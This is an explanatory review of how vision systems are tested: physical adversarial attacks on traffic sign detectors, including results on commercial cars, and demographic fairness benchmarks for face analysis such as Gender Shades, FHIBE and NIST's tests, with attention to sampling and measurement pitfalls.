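Lu and colleagues suspected that cropping explained why detectors resisted altered signs much better than classifiers did. Cropping closely around a sign and resizing the result to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws its boxes less accurately, so the pattern lands in a different part of the box each time. Eykholt and colleagues tried looser, partly random crops with the abstract stickers. Their success rate at producing the intended wrong answer fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other, but the classifiers still gave some wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Loose cropping alone therefore doesn't explain the difference.

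Both teams' results could be right because their tests differed. Patterns fitted to single pictures mostly failed against a detector in a moving car, while stickers designed for many viewpoints worked against classifiers that received neatly cropped signs. Neither team established whether someone could design a sign to fool a detector.

By December 2017, the Illinois researchers Lu, Sibai and Fabry had tested altered stop signs for *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They designed three patterns using videos of a camera approaching stop signs. They pasted each pattern into video frames, then stuck a print of it to a real sign and drove past. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN detected the signs.

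| Pattern | Pasted into frames | Printed | Unaltered sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 110 (1%) | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| 2 | 10 of 110 (9%) | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| 3 | 1 of 40 (3%) | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked almost perfectly on the screen. In the street, the detector found the sign with the first pattern more often than the unaltered sign, and only the third pattern, the most garish, made a large difference. After the same correction for ordinary misses as in the clothing tests, the third pattern hid about half the signs the detector would otherwise have found. The unaltered signs were probably harder to find because they were smaller (20 inches across instead of 30), so the correction may understate the pattern's effect.

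Background and brightness also affected detection. At close range, the detector missed a bright print of the third pattern against trees in all 7 frames, but found a dark print against the sky in 26 of 27.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt and several of his co-authors report that their original alterations were not enough to fool a detector, and they extend the method to hide stop signs from detectors in several scenes.

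### Designing a pattern for many conditions

The successful attacks share a technique that *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) named expectation over transformation. The paper presents it as a remedy for the kind of failure that Lu and colleagues had found. Instead of fitting the pattern to one picture, the designer looks for the pattern that does best on average over many simulated views. In simplified form, the designer chooses the alteration δ that minimises

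E_{t∼T} [ L( f( t(x + δ) ), y ) ]

Here x is the sign, f is the system under attack, and y is the wrong answer the attack's designer wants. A transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size or brightness, is drawn at random from a chosen range T. L is a penalty that shrinks as the system's output gets closer to y, and E is the average over the transformations.

A computer samples some transformations, applies them to the altered sign, and works out which small change to each pixel would lower the average penalty. It makes those changes and repeats the process with new transformations, often hundreds or thousands of times. Eykholt and colleagues confined the changes to sticker-shaped areas and added a penalty for colours a printer can't reproduce. They also included real photographs taken at various distances and angles, because they thought simulated transformations alone would miss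 some physical effects.

The designer of an altered road sign chooses the viewing conditions in which the pattern is meant to cause errors, and a test that draws from the same conditions shows only that the design process worked. Suppose a designer allows for distances of 5 to 20 metres in daylight, and the pattern succeeds in 90% of frames in that range and 30% of frames outside it. If half of the frames on a real drive fall outside the range, the success rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, but a test within the range would give 90%.

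Minimising an average also allows the pattern to fail in some conditions if it does well in the rest. Lu, Sibai and Fabry stopped optimising once a pattern fooled the detector in 90% of a separate set of images, so a car could still detect the sign in up to a tenth of views.

### Patches on 14,651 real signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, measured how much such tests overstate success. They simulated how a patch would look on each of 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. Four reference points on the sign determine the patch's perspective. To match the light, the program replaces each pixel value P of the patch with αP + β, where α and β are contrast and brightness settings estimated from the sign. The researchers checked the method against photographs of 44 real signs with and without a patch.

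For comparison, they built a test of a kind often used in earlier research, pasting one clean drawing of each type of sign onto street scenes at random. They used these drawings both to design the patches and to test them. For the realistic test, they designed patches on 50 of the street photographs of each type of sign and tested them on the rest. In both tests, the attacker had full access to the detector. The table gives the attack success rates for 11 groups of signs, sorted by shape and size.

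| Detector | One 10 × 10 inch patch: drawings | One 10 × 10 inch patch: street photographs | Two 10 × 20 inch patches: drawings | Two 10 × 20 inch patches: street photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Tests on the drawings overstated every attack success rate and ranked the signs differently by how easy they were to attack. Most of the overstatement seems to come from lighting. When Hingun and colleagues switched off the brightness adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Perspective had a smaller effect.

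The gap between results on drawings and on street photographs was even wider for detectors trained to resist patches. Against one such detector, a Faster R-CNN, small patches designed on the drawings succeeded in 44% of tests on drawings but only 3% of tests on street photographs. Adding random colour changes and noise while designing the patches did not help the attacker, so a wider set of transformations T is not always more realistic.

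Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches threaten road signs less than researchers had believed. This holds for small patches and for detectors with the extra training, but large patches still succeeded against ordinary detectors more than 80% of the time. The large patches are about the same size as those in the earlier physical tests on stop signs, and Hingun and colleagues accept that the high success rates in those tests are consistent with their own results.

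### Rain, fog and night in a simulator

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, tested 48 detectors on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The weather in a street photograph can't be changed afterwards, but the simulator let them set the weather, camera position and place, and then repeat exactly the same view with each attack. For each attack they generated 7,200 images, from 3 objects, 10 kinds of weather and light, 2 camera heights, 8 directions, 5 distances and 3 places.

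Most of the benchmark's 23 attacks target cars or people, and a small set of traffic signs was added to show that it can include them, so the results are only indirect evidence about signs. The average share of objects detected fell by up to half under attacks on cars. Most of the attacks on people had success rates below 20%, although they included several of the printed patches and shirts from the previous section. Some of these rates were negative, meaning the detector found people more often with the pattern than without it.

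These rates are mostly lower than those in the original papers. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because they used newer detectors and included harsher conditions. To check the effect of the conditions, they tested one detector, YOLOv7, without rain, snow, fog, night or long distances, and the attacks became markedly more effective. Many earlier success rates may therefore be accurate for clear weather at short range.

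Bad weather does not weaken every attack. *AdvSerial* (2026) used the same benchmark to test an attack on pedestrian detectors in roadside cameras, and found that the detectors' confidence dropped most when visibility was low. It tested five kinds of weather, but only at 8 to 12 metres and from one camera height.

### Four cars on a rooftop

All of these tests used detectors that researchers can download. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, including one car that could recognise both.

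The researchers recreated three hiding attacks, from Eykholt and colleagues (2018), Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). They could not inspect the cars' software, so they designed each attack against two public detectors and relied on it also working on the cars. They tested six patterns on five combinations of car and sign, running each of the 30 tests three times. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign, on sunny afternoons with light levels of 25,000 to 30,000 lux.

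In 28 of the 30 tests, the attack failed all three times. In the other two, it succeeded all three times, hiding the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on systems the attack's designer had not seen. Jia and colleagues had reported fooling one commercial car, but their attack failed on all four cars in these tests.

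Wang and colleagues found a likely reason when they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove on. Three of the four cars still registered the sign when they passed the place where it had been. These cars store a detected sign until it is no longer relevant. An attack that hides a real sign therefore has to work during the whole approach, while one that makes a car detect a fake sign needs to work only once.

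To model this, they divide the approach into m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. If f_j is the attack's success rate over the frames in stretch j, then

- hiding attack: success = f_1 × f_2 × … × f_m
- appearing attack: success = 1 − (1 − f_1)(1 − f_2) … (1 − f_m)

If the success rate is 50% in each of five stretches, a hiding attack, which must work in all five, succeeds 3% of the time, and an appearing attack, which must work in at least one, succeeds 97% of the time. The usual average over frames gives 50% for both.

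They then printed the three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors against the public detectors the attacks were designed to fool. The last column gives the formula's result, averaged over several driving speeds and storage times.

| Attack | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average over frames | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues (2018) | 42% | 10% | 24% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 7% |
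| Zhao and colleagues (2019) | 85% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 45% |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | 89% | 57% | 14% | 3% | 48% | 75% | 48% | 5% |

The formula treats the stretches as independent, but they aren't, because a pattern that works at 12 metres will probably work at 15. Even so, an attack that must succeed at every distance can't succeed more often than it does at its worst distance, so the first attack's true rate is still at most about 10%. This supports the July 2017 argument that altered signs fail somewhere along the approach. A car that stores a single detection is even harder to fool than one that takes a majority vote.

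Storage cannot fully explain the results, because the car that did not store signs resisted all six patterns, while the car that the attacks fooled did store them. Differences between the cars' detectors must also matter, but nobody outside the manufacturers can examine them.

The sample is also smaller than it appears. Wang and colleagues write that they can't calculate the statistical significance of a single test because its three runs never differed. But the bound used for small groups of wearers still applies, and it means that a test that failed all three times could have a true success rate of up to 63%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this counts all sales by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

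They did not try appearing or misclassification attacks on the cars, so their results don't contradict *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system under real driving conditions.

### Average success and worst-case success

The attack success rate in Wang and colleagues' test averaged 6.67%, but three of the four cars had a rate of 0%, and the fourth had 100% for two patterns on stop signs and 0% for everything else. Like an overall error rate, this average depends on the mix of conditions and car models tested. The worst case for the car is the highest success rate for any one combination of condition and car model.

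The average is useful for estimating how many passing cars a vandalised sign would affect. It is less useful to the maker of the vulnerable car, or for assessing the threat from an attacker who can choose the location. An attacker using the third pattern from December 2017 would choose a sign in front of trees, where the bright print went undetected in every close-range frame, rather than one against the sky.

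A car that stores detections needs to detect a sign only once, so the worst case for an attacker trying to hide the sign is the distance at which the pattern is weakest. Readers can find that distance if a report gives the success rate at each distance, but not if it gives only a single average.

Testers can find the worst case only among the conditions they try. When each condition has only a few frames, such as the seven showing the sign in front of trees, the highest of many failure rates also tends to be too high by chance. A tester can check that rate by collecting more data in the same condition.

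### Simulation and field trials

Searching for worst cases requires testing under many conditions, which is easier in simulation. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for three runs of each sign. They estimate that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. Their results therefore apply only to bright afternoons.

Field trials include anything the simulator's designers left out, such as the real lens, the printer's colours and the car's software. Lian and colleagues invite readers to tell their simulated pictures from photographs, and expect them to find it hard. Even if people can't tell the two apart, a detector may respond to them differently.

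Recent studies disagree about how much less successful attacks are in physical tests than in simulation. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches keep their effect after printing. But in one of its two experiments, the researchers photographed printouts of images that already contained the patch, which tests the effects of the printer and camera but not those of light and distance on a street. For robots that act on camera images, *Beyond the Patch* (2026) measured a slight loss of success and attributed it to lighting, shadows and print quality. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a larger loss and attributes it to clutter, noise, motion blur and distorted perspective. The size of the loss probably depends on how closely the simulation matched the physical test site, so one study's figure can't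 be used to adjust simulated results in general.

Some researchers try to combine the two methods. *AdvScene* (2026) reconstructs real places from photographs and tests whether one fixed patch keeps working under each viewing condition there. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that physical tests are often unsystematic and present isolated successes. It proposes a controlled physical protocol inspired by studies that display patches on screens. Testers can change a patch on a screen without moving anything else, but the screen, unlike a printed sign, gives off light.

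Many field trials remain small. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) again used signs on A4 paper and acknowledges that they were much smaller than real ones. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a defence on one altered speed limit sign, photographed from four distances and classified by four models. The defence raised the number of correct answers from 6 to 12 out of 16. The greatest distance was 4.58 metres, which a car at 25 mph covers in 0.4 seconds. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test car approached one printed stop sign from 50 metres, and the sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres. The car's second program, which outlines objects instead of drawing boxes around them, still found the sign at both distances.

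In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) ran a broader trial with two signs, 12 models, distances up to 20 metres and varied light. Their attack displays a pattern in near-infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras record. They report high success rates and propose a filter that blocks near-infrared light as one defence, so the result of such a test can depend on whether the camera has this filter.

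## Gender Shades and the face image sets built for balance

Researchers who test software on faces can do the reverse of the road-sign tests, varying the people while keeping the conditions nearly constant. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial gender classifiers, programs that label the face in a photograph as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru collected the portraits themselves because existing image sets contained so few dark-skinned women.

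Researchers compare face software on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test images. One of the most widely used, LFW, consists of photographs of celebrities, an estimated 77.5% of them men and 83.5% White. One face recognition system scored 97.35% on LFW, but its developers did not break this figure down by race or gender. A larger benchmark, MegaFace, contains a million pictures selected from the photo-sharing site Flickr with a face detector. If the detector tended to miss people from some group, the benchmark would include few of them, and software would never be tested on the faces that are hardest to detect.

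Buolamwini and Gebru counted the people in two other benchmarks by skin type. IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015, contained 500 public figures, and its makers had aimed for geographic diversity. Adience, from 2014, was made for testing age and gender classifiers. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use and which has six types, three of them for white skin. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They chose skin type over race because racial categories differ between countries and people in one category can have very different skin.

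| Image set | People labelled | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

IJB-A had only 22 darker-skinned women. A program that made no mistakes on them could still have a true error rate of about 13% for that group.

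### Six parliaments

The last row of the table is the set Buolamwini and Gebru built. They needed many women and a wide range of skin types, and found both by looking up which national parliaments had the most women. Rwanda ranked first in the world. Iceland, Finland and Sweden were near the top, and Senegal and South Africa were the next highest in Africa. Members' names are known, and parliaments publish their portraits under licences that allow reuse.

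Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled each portrait for gender and skin type, and a surgical dermatologist then decided the skin types. The gender labels came from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. The resulting sample is roughly balanced and, by design, not proportional to any company's customers.

The researchers ran the classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the portraits in April and May 2017.

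| Classifier | Overall error | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the subjects but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. A customer who saw only the overall accuracies, which ranged from 88% to 94%, could not have seen this disparity.

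On the older benchmarks the overall rate would have hidden even more. The formula from the first section reproduces Microsoft's overall rate from its group rates:

0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% ≈ 6.3%

With the mix of people in IJB-A, the same group rates give

0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% ≈ 2.2%

IBM's classifier would drop from 12.1% to about 5%.

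The groups are large enough to support the main finding. With about 270 darker-skinned women, IBM's 34.7% error rate has a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points. Microsoft's system made no mistakes on about 385 lighter-skinned men, so its true error rate for similar portraits of lighter-skinned men is probably below 0.8%.

### The re-test

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. IBM released a new version of its classifier within 66 days, and the other two took about 190 days. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018 and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had left out. The table shows the difference in error rate between each product's best and worst group.

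| Company | Gap in 2017 | Gap in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |

Every product still misclassified darker-skinned women most often. Amazon's product had an overall error rate of 8.7%, lower than IBM's or Face++'s had been a year earlier, but it misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

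According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, the re-test shows that the companies were able to reduce the bias, but does not prove that public naming led them to do it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their products might also have improved over the same period.

The improvement might also be partly specific to these portraits. The companies did not have the image set, but they could have rebuilt it from the details in the original paper. This was feasible, since *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) used a close copy whose makers had labelled the politicians' skin themselves. A better test of the new versions would have used different people with a similar balance of skin types and genders.

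IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women depended heavily on which answers were counted. IBM reported 3.46% on its own replica of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only answers in which the classifier's confidence was above 99%, which left out faces that were hard to classify. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer, but left out faces that a product failed to detect.

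### What the portraits could not settle

In the photos, members of parliament face the camera in even light, with neutral or smiling expressions. Buolamwini and Gebru called this an "optimistic sample" and expected higher error rates on everyday pictures, but they did not test any. The uniformity helps when comparing groups, because pose and lighting are less likely to explain the differences.

Gender Shades didn't completely rule out differences in how the portraits were taken. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, and those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Since nearly all the lighter-skinned people were European and nearly all the darker-skinned people African, the effects of photography could be mistaken for effects of the faces themselves. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed South Africa separately, where the portraits were the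 most consistent and about a fifth of the 437 members of parliament had lighter skin. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women, 23.8% of whom it misclassified. Because the subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 11% for them, which is still less than half the rate for darker-skinned women.

The check makes photography an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that skin colour is the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the classifiers' training images. Face++ misclassified only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, which suggests that dark skin alone doesn't cause the errors. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes later experiments in which skin type by itself had little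 effect on gender classification.

Photographs of real people can't easily show what causes the software's errors, because people who differ in skin colour also differ in other ways. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) instead uses rows of artificial faces that change in small steps, and annotators rate the skin tone, gender and hair length of each. A developer whose software mistakes women for men needs to know the cause, and might otherwise spend money on correcting exposure when the problem is too few short-haired women in the training pictures.

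Gender classification is also a different task from face recognition, which compares two pictures. A high error rate in gender classification doesn't imply a high error rate in face recognition, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. *Gender Shades* contains no evidence about police face recognition, although people often cite it as if it did. The US standards institute NIST has since measured recognition errors directly.

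### Paid people and labelled light

Casual Conversations, a set Facebook released in 2021, avoids several of these problems. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company paid 3,011 adults in Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans and Richmond to talk about various topics on camera. The participants agreed to the use of their likenesses and gave their own age and gender. Eight raters voted on each person's skin type, and a vote counted half if the rater was unsure. The set contains 45,186 videos of about a minute each, roughly 15 per person.

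The makers also marked the videos recorded in dim light. They then selected a smaller set with two videos of each person, one bright and one dark where possible. Of its 6,022 videos, 37.3% are dark. Testers can therefore compare the same face in two kinds of light, which was not possible with the parliamentary portraits.

Hazirbas and colleagues used the recordings to test five deepfake detectors, programs meant to distinguish manipulated videos of people from real ones. The five had won a public contest in which nearly half of the private test videos came from Casual Conversations. The researchers scored the detectors by log loss, a penalty that is largest when a program gives a high probability to the wrong answer. The first-place detector's log loss was 0.147 on skin type I, the lightest, and 0.265 on type VI, the darkest. The other four also did worse on type VI than on type I.

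The penalty did not rise steadily from lighter to darker skin, as all five detectors did better on type IV than on types II and III. Buolamwini and Gebru put type IV in the darker group, while Hazirbas and colleagues suggest pairing it with type III, and this choice can change the size of the gap between groups. Lighting made little difference, and four of the five detectors had a slightly lower penalty on dark videos. The detector with the lowest penalty on these videos had come third in the contest.

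The set's results for gender classifiers are harder to interpret. LightFace, the most accurate of the three tested, scored 61% to 62% on skin types II to IV and 42% on types V and VI, which Hazirbas and colleagues take as a clear bias. But its overall score was 44%, while a simple average would be around 55%, since the lightest two types, the middle two and the darkest two each make up about a third of the people. One possible cause is that 0.1% of participants gave their gender as "Other", an answer these classifiers do not give. If the scores are averages over gender categories, even one such person in a group could add a third category with a score of zero, which would lower a score of 62% to about 41%. The real gap may therefore be much smaller than reported.

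The set is small and comes from one country, so its licence allows only testing, not training. It includes no children, and it can't show how software performs on people in other countries.

### Unequal accuracy and unequal robustness

*Gender Shades* measured unequal accuracy, the difference in error rates between groups on the same kind of picture. A system can also be unequally robust, meaning that worse conditions harm its performance more for one group than another. The invented detector in the first section was equally accurate across groups in daylight but unequally robust to dusk, which harmed its performance mainly on dark-skinned people. To measure both, a tester needs each group's error rate before and after the change in conditions, c_g and d_g. The tester then compares the increases, d_g − c_g, across groups to measure unequal robustness.

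The choice of measure can affect the conclusion. If group A's error rate rises from 1% to 10% and group B's from 11% to 20%, both rates rise by 9 percentage points, so by this measure the system is equally robust for both groups. But group A's errors have increased tenfold, while group B's have less than doubled. A report that gives all four rates lets readers judge for themselves.

In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested how well face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and three from academic research, handle corrupted pictures. They took 66,662 pictures from four sets, including one frame from each of many Casual Conversations videos, and limited each combination of demographic groups to 1,500 pictures per set. They then digitally applied 15 kinds of corruption to every picture, such as blur, noise, artificial snow and changes in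 brightness, at five levels of severity. Including the originals, they tested the detectors on 5,066,312 pictures.

The four sets did not record where the faces were, so Dooley and colleagues used the boxes a detector drew on the original picture as the reference for those it drew on the corrupted version. This isolates the effect of the corruption and avoids drawing tens of thousands of boxes by hand. But a face the detector misses both times counts as a stable result, so the detector could appear more robust than it is for a group whose faces it often misses in the original pictures.

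An earlier version of the study, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, covers only the three commercial detectors but reports simpler figures. It counts an error whenever corruption changes the number of faces the detector finds. On Casual Conversations, the rates were

| Group or condition | Error rate after corruption |
|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 8.5% |
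| Darker skin | 9.7% |
| Women | 8.9% |
| Men | 9.6% |
| Bright light | 7.8% |
| Dim light | 12.5% |

According to the paper, the error rate on clean pictures was far below 1%, so the hidden misses probably matter little here. Dim light raised the error rate about four times as much as darker skin did.

The 2022 study found the same pattern with six detectors. Corruption affected the oldest people more than the middle-aged in every set. In Casual Conversations, the only set with labels for skin type, it affected darker skin more than lighter skin with all six detectors. In 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and image set, the detector did worse on masculine-looking people than on feminine-looking ones, the opposite of the result in *Gender Shades*. Dooley and colleagues suggest this may be because women's hair makes the head take up more of the picture, but they had no data on hair to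 test the idea. The two studies tested different tasks, so their findings don't conflict, but they show that testers can't assume every kind of face software will serve the same group worst.

The gap between darker and lighter skin also varied unexpectedly with lighting. It was present in bright light and fell to zero in dim light. A tester who expected the opposite and filmed only in dim light would have missed the gap.

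These comparisons have two weaknesses. Casual Conversations contributed more than 1.6 million of the pictures, counting the corrupted copies, but they show at most 3,011 people, so the evidence about skin type is much weaker than the number of pictures suggests. The corruptions were also added after the photographs were taken, and darkening a finished picture doesn't reproduce the loss of detail in a dark-skinned face when a camera sets its exposure for a bright background. The labels for dim light refer to real lighting, so that comparison is more informative about actual cameras.

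The 2021 paper also measured the accuracy of Amazon's gender classifier by comparing its predictions with the genders that participants had given. The classifier was wrong for 9.1% of people on clean pictures and 21.6% on corrupted ones.

### FACET and FHIBE

Two later sets cover more tasks than face analysis. Meta released FACET in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*. It has about 32,000 photographs showing about 50,000 people, drawn from a collection that Meta already had. Annotators marked each person's apparent age group, gender presentation and skin tone, and chose from 52 categories such as doctor or guitarist. A tester can check whether a program recognises doctors equally well for men and women. But the labels record how people looked to the annotators, so a test on FACET can't show how a system performs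 by actual age or self-reported gender.

Sony's research arm, Sony AI, went back to recruiting participants for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues presented in *Nature* in November 2025. It has more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions. According to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, participants received detailed information about the project and its risks before they consented. Sony AI paid them, and they supplied many of the labels.

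| Image set | People | Images | Origin | Recruited and paid | Source of personal labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Parliaments | 1,270 | 1,270 | Six parliaments | No | Researchers, dermatologist |
| Casual Conversations | 3,011 | 45,186 videos | Five US cities | Yes | Participants; raters for skin type |
| FACET | About 50,000 | About 32,000 | Existing collection | No | Annotators |
| FHIBE | Almost 2,000 | Over 10,000 | 81 countries or regions | Yes | Largely participants |

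The first results from FHIBE concern both image sets and models. For the image sets, Sony AI compared FHIBE with 27 existing sets of human images, and Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports that none of them fully passed. The comparison covered how the sets were made, including their diversity and consent, not how accurately any model performs. FHIBE did well, which is unsurprising because Sony AI also chose the criteria.

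When tested on the pictures, some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", which the image set's makers traced partly to the greater variety of these people's hairstyles. Dooley and colleagues could only guess at factors like this because their image sets had no labels for them. Testing also found a bias that error rates for face detection would not reveal. When testers asked image question-answering models a neutral question about a person's occupation, the answers were skewed against people with certain pronouns and ancestries, as Engadget also reports.

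FHIBE covers many countries and regions, but if its participants were spread evenly, there would be only about 25 from each. A model that made no mistakes on 25 people could still have a true error rate of up to about 12% for that country, and splitting those 25 by sex or age would leave very few people to compare. The set is better suited to comparing large groups that cut across countries than to certifying a product for use in a single country.

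### Found photographs and recruited people

Each of these image sets was built either by collecting existing photographs or by recruiting people to make new ones. MegaFace has a million images from Flickr, about 100 times as many as FHIBE. Existing photographs also show people in crowds, at weddings and half-turned from the camera, scenes that are laborious to stage. With a large collection, researchers can discard images to reduce imbalance between groups, as Dooley and colleagues did by capping each group at 1,500.

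However, the pictures rarely come with facts about the people in them. Annotators guessed the ages in Adience. For UTKFace, another of the sets that Dooley and colleagues used, an algorithm estimated age, gender and ethnicity before people checked the results. IBM used age and gender classifiers to add labels to Diversity in Faces, a set it made from Flickr photographs after the *Gender Shades* audit. If a test treated those labels as correct, similar classifiers would score higher for making the same mistakes.

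Nobody had asked the people in those photographs to help test face recognition either, although they or their friends had put the pictures online under licences that allow reuse. Such sets can also become unusable. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* announces that the League will no longer supply the parliamentary portraits, because European data protection law now covers many of them. The League instead released the 2017 classifiers' outputs, which researchers can use to re-analyse the old test but not to test a new product on the same faces.

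Recruiting people solves the problem of labels, since the tester can ask them their age and photograph them again in different light, but it costs far more. The press release for the FHIBE paper, Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a set of about 10,000 images, which was difficult and expensive to make, according to the release's Japanese version. Dooley and colleagues spent $17,508 on their whole experiment, which used 500 times as many pictures, because they made nearly all of them by computer from photographs that others had collected.

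People who volunteer for a paid photo session may also differ from those who would refuse, and they know that they are being photographed. FHIBE's participants can withdraw their images later, so two companies that test their products a year apart may test them on slightly different groups of people. A test report should state which version of the set was used and how many people from each group were still in it.

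## NIST's face recognition tests on government photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on government photographs of millions of people. These photographs come with recorded facts about the people in them. A visa record, for example, gives the person's age, sex and country of birth, and border officers may photograph the same traveller again years later.

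NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test, is a programme of technology tests. Developers anywhere in the world can submit an algorithm free of charge. NIST runs it unaltered on photographs it does not release, and publishes the results under the developer's name. NIST does not certify products, and many of the algorithms are prototypes.

Some of the tests involve searching a database, and others involve verification, which compares two photographs. In verification, the *false match rate* is the share of pairs showing different people that the software accepts as one person. The *false non-match rate* is the share of pairs showing one person that it rejects.

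### The 2019 report

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), often cited as NISTIR 8280, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, drawn from four collections.

| Photographs | Quality | Information on origin |
|---|---|---|
| US arrests (mugshots) | Good | Race |
| Applications for immigration benefits | Good | Country of birth |
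| Visa applications | Good | Country of birth |
| Border crossings into the US | Lower, because officers had little time and poor surroundings | Country of birth |

Three of the collections had no record of ethnicity, so NIST used country of birth instead. Country of birth is a poor proxy for ethnicity in countries with many immigrants, so NIST used only 24 countries, in seven regions, with relatively little long-distance immigration. The results by country therefore cover people born in Nigeria or Poland, but not people born in London or Chicago to Nigerian or Polish parents.

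False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China instead had low rates for East Asian faces, probably because their developers had trained them on more such faces. Women had two to five times the rate of men, and the oldest adults and youngest children had higher rates than the middle-aged. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rate.

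False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and how the groups ranked depended on the photographs. Black people had the lowest rate in mugshots, but in the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Grother and colleagues attribute the change to image quality, since the police use a photographic set-up designed for both dark and light skin. They also warn that the differences between races in the mugshots may come from the time between a person's two photographs, because faces change with age.

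NIST (2019) tested searches on only one FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots. Most algorithms with large differentials in verification also had them in searches, but a few developers submitted search algorithms that had no detectable differential in false positives and were among the most accurate.

### Which strangers to compare

A test of false matches needs pairs of different people, which testers call impostor pairs. The tester chooses how to form these pairs, and readers can easily overlook this choice of test population. The tester can pair people at random, or pair each person with a stranger of the same sex, age group and origin.

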